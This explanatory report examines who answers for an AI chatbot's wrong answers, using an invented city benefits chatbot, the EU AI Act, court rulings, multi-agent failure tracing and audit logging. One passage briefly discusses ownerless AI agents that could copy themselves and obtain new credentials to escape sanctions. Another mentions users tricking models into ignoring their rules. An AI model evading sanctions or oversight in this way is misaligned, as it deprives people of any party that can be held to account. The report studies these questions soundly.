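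The benefits chatbot is a small example of the problem. A wrong "you do not qualify" can cost a resident the whole payment, while a wrong "you qualify" may lead her to waste an afternoon on a form. The contract could count each as one error, which is easy to check. Or it could count wrong refusals more heavily, which would push the contractor towards having the chatbot say "you qualify" more often and leave caseworkers with more applications to reject. In either case, the contract manager can use the contract to check whether the contractor met the standard, but not to decide which standard the city should have set.

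One reply is that giving accounts exposes bad standards. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake-relief scenario, a robot carrying supplies meets an obstacle that is missing from its map, and wounded people get worse while they wait. The operator asks why the robot did not request a new mapping flight. Its rules allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed its rules, but the one-day threshold was too long for an earthquake, so the operator lowers it to one hour. Lechterman accepts that accounts can help people diagnose problems and refine standards in this way. But the robot's account supplied only a fact, which the operator judged by a value they already held, that the wounded mattered more than saving a flight.

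Lechterman also concedes that people widely agree on certain basic rights and obvious harms, so a forum can act on these without a complete theory of justice. This reply covers most of the resident's case, because the law fixes who qualifies for the payment and the tribunal can find the chatbot's answer wrong without deciding whether the benefit rules are fair.

Another proposal, from Reuben Binns, is to admit only justifications that every citizen could be expected to endorse. Lechterman replies that this removes the most parochial reasons but leaves most disputes in AI ethics unresolved. For example, a reasonable citizen could defend either of the two ways of counting errors.

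One could also ask who sets the standard rather than what it says. Novelli and colleagues already require both sides to recognise the standards as legitimate. If an elected council decided how to weigh wrong refusals, voters could hold it to account for the decision. The voters would still need a standard for judging the council, so Lechterman's objection survives, but democracies have a procedure for living with disagreement about that standard. Whoever writes down a standard should also record who chose it and how others can challenge it.

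### Could the chatbot be the answering party?

Novelli and colleagues list only people and organisations as answering parties when they apply their features to AI. The law currently takes the same approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood, and that in *Moffatt v Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations. Some researchers nevertheless want AI systems to answer for themselves, at least in part.

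Kun's three tests of information, discussion and sanction are a useful place to start. He complains that today's AI often fails all three, but he usually applies them to the AI together with the people behind it. In his account, the forum questions "a responsible party", and its sanctions lead to updates to the AI. The main advantage of his approach is that the tests can be applied without a theory of machine minds.

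Kun's example of success is pymetrics, which screened job applicants for other companies. In 2020 an audit team working with pymetrics checked, among other things, how it applied the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's, so if half the men pass, at least 40% of the women must. Pymetrics supplied the information and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors published their findings. Kun treats publication as the sanction and concedes that the discussion stage was missing. In Houston, by contrast, a school district rated teachers with a proprietary algorithm, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it calculated the ratings. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm. In both cases, the ones who answered or failed to answer were people.

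A chatbot on its own seems to do well on the first two tests (although its stated reasons may not be the real ones), but it fails the third. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that to assert something, a speaker must be open to a sanction that is bad for them, even if it is only a loss of credibility. In their view, language models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this "sanction incapacity" and quotes an engineering manager: "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

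According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that being open to modification or deletion is enough to make an AI accountable, even though it cannot be responsible because it lacks the relevant intentions. Their argument depends largely on whether modifying an AI counts as a sanction. Kun treats updates as a separate step after the sanction, but allows that the two can overlap. If a consequence is meant only to improve future behaviour, retraining the model achieves that. Retraining is a poor substitute if the consequence should also give the answering party a reason to take care beforehand, because the prospect of retraining probably does not make a benefits chatbot answer more carefully.

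Cranefield and Oren build on the idea that accountability is largely about improvement. They want software agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, both to give accounts and to demand them. While working, such an agent would keep a trace of the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, the reasons for its choice and the result. When questioned, it would select what the forum needs, since few people could read the whole trace, and then answer "why" and "what if" questions. It could also decide when another agent's failure justifies an inquiry. For example, a passenger has no reason to start one if the driver estimated 20 to 30 minutes and the taxi took 25.

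The proposal is most attractive where agents from many organisations work together and no one has set the rules of their interaction in advance. The agents hold the details of what happened, and they can accept a new rule without having to suffer. So far, however, the proposal is a research agenda with a fictional example. Cranefield and Oren list as open problems what to record, what counts as an adequate account and how to choose a remedy. They also set aside the accountability of the organisations that develop and deploy the agents, so their proposal does not relieve those organisations of it.

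People may mistake the machine's account for the organisation's. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a user of a language-model system deals first with the system, leaving the people behind it to a second phase. The system seems responsive, and it becomes harder to see who is responsible. A resident who receives a courteous explanation and an apology from the city's chatbot might believe that the city has heard her complaint.

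The best legal argument for treating an AI as the answering party concerns systems without an owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim if the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law treats the ship as a defendant for practical reasons, without assuming that it is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. The authorities could also require agents to hold capital or insurance in advance.

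Leibo and colleagues think the simpler rule that every AI must have a human or corporate sponsor will fail too often, because a sponsor can die, hide or claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. They add, citing work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, that an agent with its own property has something to lose and may therefore respond to the threat of sanctions.

Unlike a ship, a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader dissolves one company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises it about punishing an agent's registered identity. *How to Count AIs* addresses the prior problem of establishing which AI did the harm when agents can copy, split and merge. Leibo and colleagues suggest registers, deposits and a rule that others refuse to deal with sanctioned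 agents. Such a system might work, but people would have to build and police it.

Critics fear that companies would use artificial persons to escape their own duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a warning that "electronic persons" could become a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibilities but cannot be punished. The European Commission rejected the idea, and its expert group advised in 2019 that liability should rest with existing people and organisations. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) makes it a design principle that nobody may shift accountability to the AI. Even if the critics are wrong about ownerless agents, the argument from ships does not apply to the benefits chatbot, because its owners are easy to find. Arresting a ship also secures payment but no explanation, so the comparison supports liability better than accountability.

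The remaining view is that a chatbot speaks only as a stand-in for people. In the everyday example that best supports this view, someone orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and receives socks. The customer has a complaint against Amazon, and it would be odd to demand an apology from the device. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion. On this view, the city told the resident through a chatbot that she does not qualify, just as it might have told her by letter.

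In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts this for simple orders but not for conversation with a system that keeps learning from its user. If such an assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, or fails to switch on the oven, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to blame the manufacturer, because the product has to make mistakes to learn and the manufacturer could neither predict nor control this one. Yet a statement or a promise creates an obligation to the person who hears it. Löhr concludes that either the machine does not really speak or we must widen our idea of responsibility to include it, and prefers the second option.

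The objection is weaker against the benefits chatbot. The city offers it as a source of official advice, and residents have not agreed to train it by putting up with its mistakes. The city can predict that the chatbot will give some wrong answers, even if it may not be able to predict which ones. Lack of control is not a complete defence either. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Lechterman cites, holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done, even if they are not responsible for it themselves.

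But the stand-in view leaves open whom the chatbot stands in for. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say it stands in for the engineers who designed the system, while Nickel allows that it may be persons, companies or "nobody at all". For the wrong answer the resident received, the candidates are the model developer, the contractor and the city office.

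## How to decide who answers for what

The resident who missed her deadline could complain to the city office, the contractor or the model developer, and each could plausibly blame another. When many people or organisations contribute to a harm, it is often hard to tell who should answer for it. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

### Many hands and three other barriers

In a 1996 article about society's growing dependence on computers, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as the first of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restated all four for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

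Nissenbaum described four levels at which "many hands" make it hard to decide who answers for a software failure: nobody in a company makes every decision, different teams write different parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds more people, since separate groups may choose the task, collect the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow when another group selects the model. Builders also adapt general-purpose models that many people at other companies helped make. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless see tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

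Another barrier to accountability is that developers can call errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards. In 1996 this was often an obvious excuse. It is more plausible in machine learning, because even a well-made model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say they expected six wrong results in every hundred. If accuracy falls well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug, although the cause may be negligence.

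People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet caused the injury but intended nothing. People can also blame a known error rate. Once engineers show that a system stays within its rate, they can treat the rate as a property of the machine, even though people decided it was good enough. Similarly, if the city blamed chance for the answer the resident got, it would leave out the contractor's decision to let the software pick tokens at random.

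The last barrier is ownership without liability. Technology companies claim strong property rights in their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some suppliers have refused to let independent auditors examine their systems, citing trade secrets. Others blame the user for misusing an unclear product, and Cooper and colleagues give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

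How high these barriers are depends partly on what people will accept. Many computer scientists attributed unfair discrimination by algorithms to biased or unbalanced training data and expected developers to correct for it, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues want a similar attitude to other harms. They also recommend strict liability, under which a party must compensate victims even if nobody proves that it was at fault. They would place this liability on those best able to prevent the harm. The resident could then be compensated without finding out whose mistake it was, but the parties would still need to know what each of them controls to settle who explains what.

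### What each party controls and can see

It is fair to ask a party to answer for something it controlled and could have known about. The table applies this test to the benefits chatbot, and its details are invented.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, its versions and the dates on which it withdraws them | Its own test results, and the requests it receives from the contractor's software | Honest documentation, known weaknesses and notice of changes |
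| Contractor | The instructions, document search, sampling settings, testing and choice of model | The full logs, but not the training data or the reasons for a model update | Testing the chatbot on the city's benefit rules, keeping the search current and repairing known errors |
| City office | Its guidance, the contract, the questions the chatbot may answer and whether it stays in service | Complaints, test results and any logs that the contract entitles it to see | The wrong answer (to the resident), the decision to give such advice by chatbot, and putting the mistake right |
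| Resident | The wording of her question and the facts she gives | Her own conversation and the public guidance | The truth of the facts she gives |
| Regulator | Inspections and penalties within its powers | Whatever it can lawfully demand | Whether it used its powers |

The city has to answer for the wording of each reply, even though it does not directly control it. This is fair because the city chose to advise residents through a chatbot and could have restricted it to linking to the relevant page. The resident also has no other benefits office to go to and no contract with the companies behind the chatbot. The city should therefore answer to her first, and then demand an account from the contractor, which can demand one from the model developer.

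Who answers to the city depends on the fault. If the chatbot's search returned an outdated rule, the contractor may have failed to refresh its index, or the city may have left the old page online. If the guidance was unclear, the contractor could reasonably send the complaint back to the city. If the search found the right page and the model missed an exception in it, perhaps nobody was careless. The contractor should then explain whether its tests covered such exceptions, and the developer should explain whether it knew of the weakness and disclosed it. The city's answer to the resident does not depend on the cause, so none of this should delay it.

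Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that users should also be among the answering parties, because users can trick a model into ignoring its rules or use it for scams and cyberattacks. They add that developers should not be able to shift their own blame onto users. But a resident who asks an ordinary question and believes the reply has not misused the model.

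### The weakest link

The city is less able to get answers from those further along the chain. It can make demands of the contractor because it pays them, but it may have no contract with the model developer. The contractor has one, but probably on standard terms it had little chance to negotiate. Neither the city nor the contractor can order the developer to explain how it trained the model, keep an old version running or correct a weakness, unless a contract or a law gives them that right.

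Percy and d'Avila Garcez write that developers revise their leading models without publishing a schedule in advance. Each revision brings abilities and limitations that the developers only partly understand, and companies that use the model over the internet understand them even less. Five years earlier, they write, it was reasonable to build accountability around the team that made an application, because most of the risk arose there, but much of it now arises in the underlying model.

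Even a very large customer can have this problem. Percy and d'Avila Garcez mention a dispute, still under way in May 2026, between Anthropic and the US Department of War over safeguards against using Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance. They disagreed about whether the company or its government customer should set the terms of use, and a $200 million contract was at risk. A city office has far less bargaining power. The example also shows why developers might not want to take orders from deployers, since a customer's demands can be harmful too.

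Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose making each layer accountable for its own contribution. The developer would supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, the application builder would rely on them by contract, and independent auditors would check them. For the benefits chatbot, the contractor could ask the developer for advance notice of version changes, continued access to the old version for a time, and help investigating serious errors. The city could then require the contractor to pass on what it learns.

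This arrangement works only if the buyer can refuse a bad offer. If every suitable developer rejects such terms, the contractor has to accept the risk or give up the work. It may be able to change supplier, as the Government Digital Service did with GOV.UK Chat, but that would not oblige the old supplier to explain a past error. Buyers with little bargaining power therefore need the law to impose some of these duties.

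### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not users pay. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. These roles do not correspond one-to-one with the parties in the table. If the benefits chatbot were in the EU and carried only the city's name, the city might count as its provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service.

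The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before release. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Both have duties concerning logs. Public bodies must also assess how their use of certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights.

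A deployer can take on the provider's duties later. Article 25, which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces, sets out three ways in which this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The parties can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
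- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these could easily surprise a city office. Suppose the office bought a general office assistant and told its caseworkers to use it to assess who qualifies for essential public benefits. That is a high-risk use, so the city could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply the information the city needed, but it would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

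It is less clear whether the benefits chatbot is high-risk as it stands. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that give access to essential public services as high-risk. A chatbot that only explains the rules is probably outside this category, but one that tells a resident she does not qualify comes much closer to evaluating her eligibility, even if the city describes its answers as information.

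The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give those who build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. This helps the contractor understand the model it is using, but does not entitle the city to an explanation of a particular wrong answer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Chaturvedi and colleagues say the high-risk duties start in August 2026, which was the original date for most of them but is now wrong.

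| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation from developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking generated text and images, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as deciding on benefits, credit or jobs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
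| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers only part of the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, confirms that it does not cover the duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people. The provider of the benefits chatbot must therefore already make clear to residents that they are talking to a machine. But the provider need not meet the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, even if the chatbot is one.

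RTR, an Austrian regulator, lists six kinds of actor under the Act, including providers, deployers and importers, and notes that affected persons, such as the resident, are not among them. She could complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but she would have to rely on other law to recover her missed benefit.

### Two rulings on who answers for a false statement

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the chatbot suggested he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare after travelling. It also linked to a page that contradicted this advice. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. According to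 Business Law Today, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quotes the tribunal's reply that Air Canada was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity" that had to answer for itself. These words are the tribunal's interpretation of a submission that the airline had not explained, though commentators often quote them as the airline's own argument.

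The tribunal called the submission remarkable and held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website. It then went through the elements of negligent misrepresentation, which the Canadian law firm Lerners lists: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages.

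Moffatt did not have to show which component had failed or which supplier had built it, so the problem of many hands did not block the claim. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports. This did not make the airline liable for every mistake, so a company that could show thorough testing might have a better defence. The tribunal is a small-claims body, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was also probably not a language model, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that month.

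The German case concerns Google's AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. Google's search box had suggested searching for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". In January 2026, such searches produced overviews that accused the publisher and its subsidiary of dishonest practices, including luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and linked them to unrelated companies. The first source in the overview was a law firm's warning about someone else. The publishers complained on 2 February by letter, email and then Google's online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text.

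Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, so it would be liable only once somebody had notified it of an obvious violation. It did not think the publishers had done so. It added that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, and that there was no danger of repetition because the disputed text had since disappeared.

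The Munich court, LG München I (2026), rejected these arguments on 28 May and prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations. It found that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under its own headings, advised readers what to do and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. Earlier German rulings had protected search engines because they cannot check the whole internet and the internet would be unusable without them. But the judges said that Google could compare its own summaries with their sources, and that people could search perfectly well without the summaries.

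The links in the overview did not excuse Google either. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which the publisher is liable even if a careful reader could find the truth inside the paper. It added that the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to check every link. The fact that the text had changed was not enough either, because Google had made no binding promise and its algorithms could produce the accusations again.

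The argument most relevant to the problem of many hands is that the publishers might have had nobody to sue. They could not have sued the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, they might not have been able to sue Google either over a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

The judges did not need to decide whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. They refused to prohibit two of the statements, one because the publishers had not shown that it was untrue and the other because it did not appear in the overviews. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points out that the ruling is an interim injunction. Google announced an appeal in June, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*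 (2026).

Days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's claims over AI search results about imitation scents. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that the court found no trademark infringement, and no breach of competition law because the two companies were not competitors. The two rulings are compatible because the Berlin claims did not concern false accusations. But the Berlin ruling means that calling a summary the search company's own statement would not decide every kind of claim.

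In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues from the Air Canada and Munich cases that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing mistakes by AI would reward companies for replacing their staff. He concedes that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews. He calculates that, with an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This figure is too high unless every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it could lead to many claims.

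Schneier's rule fits the resident's complaint against the city well. The Munich reasoning fits it less well. Google trained the model, built the product and offered it to the public, so it could hardly claim that somebody else controlled the algorithms, but the city could make that claim. The city's best reply to the resident would then be that it took reasonable care in choosing and testing the chatbot, so the contractor's test results matter even if the contractor is not a party to the dispute.

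### Whom people blame

People do not always assign blame according to who had control. In research published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

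In a 2021 study of bail decisions, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked people to judge humans and AI systems doing the same task. Participants blamed the two to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions. They assigned more responsibility to the humans in other senses, such as having a duty to get the decision right.

These studies used imagined cases and neither involved a chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence of what residents would think. Still, they suggest that if a caseworker repeats the chatbot's mistake to a resident, people may blame the caseworker and overlook the software. People may also accept that the machine is to blame, which lets the organisations behind it act as if the matter were closed. The city should therefore decide who answers for mistakes before an incident, rather than wait to see whom people blame.

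### When several models act before anyone looks

The cases so far involve one model answering one question. An AI agent can instead carry out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, and several agents can divide the work. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility if an agent buys something its owner does not want.

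Suppose the city replaced its chatbot with five agents. One collects the resident's details, another finds the rules, a third decides whether she qualifies, a fourth fills in the application and a fifth, which another company runs, files it. Nobody checks their work until the end. If each agent is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the application will be correct with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so roughly one application in ten would be wrong.

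The error can also be hard to locate. If the second agent retrieves an outdated rule, the third may apply it correctly and the fourth may fill in the form correctly. The error becomes visible only when the benefits agency rejects the application, several steps later.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators recorded the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which correcting the agent's error would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and step from the logs.

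The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for the exact step was 14.2%. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through the log one step at a time worked better for finding the step. AgenTracer, a small model introduced later that year, was trained partly on failures created by inserting errors into successful runs. It outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18% on Who&When. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the figures are a better guide to the difficulty of the task than to what the best systems can now do.

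Even a perfect trace would not settle who should answer. In the city's case, the second agent's search was the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the application. But the third agent might have noticed that the rule was out of date, and its builder may have promised that it would check. Under the definition, the decisive error is the earliest one, but a forum might reasonably care more about whoever had a duty to catch it.

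A trace also identifies a piece of software, but a forum needs an organisation that can answer to it. The contracts should state who answers for each agent's output and who must check what one agent passes to the next. Otherwise the company that files the application could say it filed exactly what it received, and the contractor could reply that it expected the company to check.

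## How to keep records that let others reconstruct an answer

To explain the chatbot's answer to the resident, the city office needs to know how the system produced it. The office has to rely on what the software recorded when she asked, because people can seldom recover missing details months later.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability turns accountability into requirements on software. A programmer can make the system store the model version behind every answer, and a tester can check that it does, even though a programmer cannot build a tribunal or a duty to explain. Kroll drew up requirements from descriptions of traceability in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools.

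Traceability in Kroll's sense requires more than a log, because people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. A log might show that the contractor's instructions asked for one-sentence replies. The tribunal would need a record of the design decision to learn who chose that rule and whether they knew that short replies tend to omit exceptions. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, writes that transparency is useful "only insofar as it serves accountability", so a team should start with the questions a forum will ask. Albiston and colleagues note that the evidence a system should produce varies widely between fields, so no single list of records fits every system.

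*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) warns that records can connect every step without showing that any step was sound. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between things such as a requirement and a test. The contractor could meet that definition by linking each change in its instructions to a ticket number, even if nobody had tested the change. Justifiability depends on whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision. The contractor should therefore store the test results with the approval that relied on them, although a forum would still have to judge whether the results were good enough.

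### Records of the system and records of an answer

Some records describe the system as a whole. A model card sets out what a model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. A data sheet describes where a dataset came from, and an evaluation report gives test results. The city could not use any of these to find out what happened when a particular resident asked a question.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that such documents are snapshots, often compiled by hand for a particular release. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that its underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, instructions and settings were in use that day, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations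 these details are scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

They propose a running, time-stamped record of changes and decisions, in which each approval appears next to the technical change it authorised, with the approver's name, reasons and conditions. They also wrote a small software library to show this is feasible. Their cases are hypothetical, and they concede that the order of events does not prove that one caused another.

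The record of each answer needs seven fields in addition to the exact question and answer. The table shows these fields for the benefits chatbot, with invented details.

| Field | Who holds it | What it could reveal about the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The contractor | Which benefit rules were in force |
| Model version | The contractor has the name it received; only the model developer knows what actually ran | Whether the error followed an update |
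| Instructions | The contractor | Whether they favoured short, definite replies |
| Retrieved passages | The contractor has the text sent to the model; the city has the original pages | Whether the search returned outdated rules |
| Settings | The contractor, except for any defaults that the developer keeps to itself | Whether chance could have changed the answer |
| Tool calls | The contractor, and whoever runs the database or calculator | Whether the model received wrong data |
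| Reviewer action | The city office | Whether a caseworker saw the answer, and approved or changed it |

Builders can easily forget the last field because it comes from a person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording human approvals, overrides and corrections along with the system's actions.

Several of these entries are useful only if someone has also kept the system's records. An entry that reads "instructions, version 14" is useless if the contractor has overwritten version 14, and so is an entry that refers to a web page the city has since edited.

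The city answers to the resident first, but it holds very little of this evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a common problem under EU law. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents or the configuration. The city's contract should therefore list the fields the contractor must record, because a right to "the logs" would cover only what the contractor kept.

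The model developer may refuse to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the version identifier. An auditor could then check that the contractor's record matches the developer's without seeing the developer's confidential information. The signature would prove who made the statement, but not that it was true.

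Even a complete record may not let anyone reproduce the answer, partly because tokens are chosen at random. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which the software that runs a model changed its outputs even with the same model and settings. The log therefore needs the exact wording of the answer. Rerunning the question can still help find the cause of an error. If the chatbot wrongly refuses the resident in 95 of 100 reruns, the cause is probably in the instructions, the passages or the model. If it refuses her in only three, the original refusal was probably due to chance. But the contractor can run this test only while the developer still offers the old version of the model.

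### 99% logged, 82% reconstructible

Suppose the benefits chatbot gave 10,000 answers in one month and the contractor's software logged 9,900 of them. Of those records, 1,700 don't name the exact model version, and the other 8,200 are complete. The contractor can truthfully report that it logged 99% of answers, but an investigator could reconstruct only 82% of them.

The resident's chances depend on which records lack a version. Those 1,700 records might contain only a general name that the developer uses for whichever release is newest. At about 333 answers a day, they amount to roughly five days of use. If they all came from the five days after an update, the contractor would be missing the version when a new fault was most likely to appear.

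Gaps in different fields can also leave fewer complete records than the count for any single field suggests. Suppose instead that 8,200 of the 9,900 records had the version and 9,000 had the retrieved passages. Between 7,300 and 8,200 records would then have both, depending on how far the gaps overlapped. Separate completeness figures for each field would not show how many records have both, so the contractor should count the answers for which every necessary field is present.

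It also needs a count of answers from a source outside the log, since nobody can find the 100 missing answers by studying the 9,900 recorded ones. Ojewale and colleagues recommend the usual protection against tampering, which is to store a hash with each entry. A hash is a short code that software computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches, so an auditor can detect the change. The auditor still can't detect an answer that the software never recorded. Someone who controls the whole log could also alter an entry undetected by recomputing its hash and every later one, unless an outsider has a copy of one of the hashes that were replaced.

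The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not specify what the benefits chatbot's logs should contain. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) summarises Article 12 as requiring that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace and verify what it did. According to Ojewale and colleagues, regulators should be able to use the logs to check whether the system operated as intended. Article 12 gives purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. If the chatbot counts as high-risk, its provider will have to decide which fields to record before the requirement takes effect in December 2027.

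### How much model developers disclose

The contractor can record a version only if the developer identifies it. The best survey of what developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, most recently in December 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest their scores.

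The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025.

The two indicators that matter most for keeping records of a chatbot's answers are whether a company publishes a change log and whether it discloses how it numbers and retires versions. All 13 companies publish a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI do not disclose how they handle versions. Amazon did in 2024 for its earlier Titan models, when it promised to tell customers about each new version and give them time to move. A contractor that builds on one of these six companies' models may learn that something changed but be unable to tell which version gave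 a particular answer.

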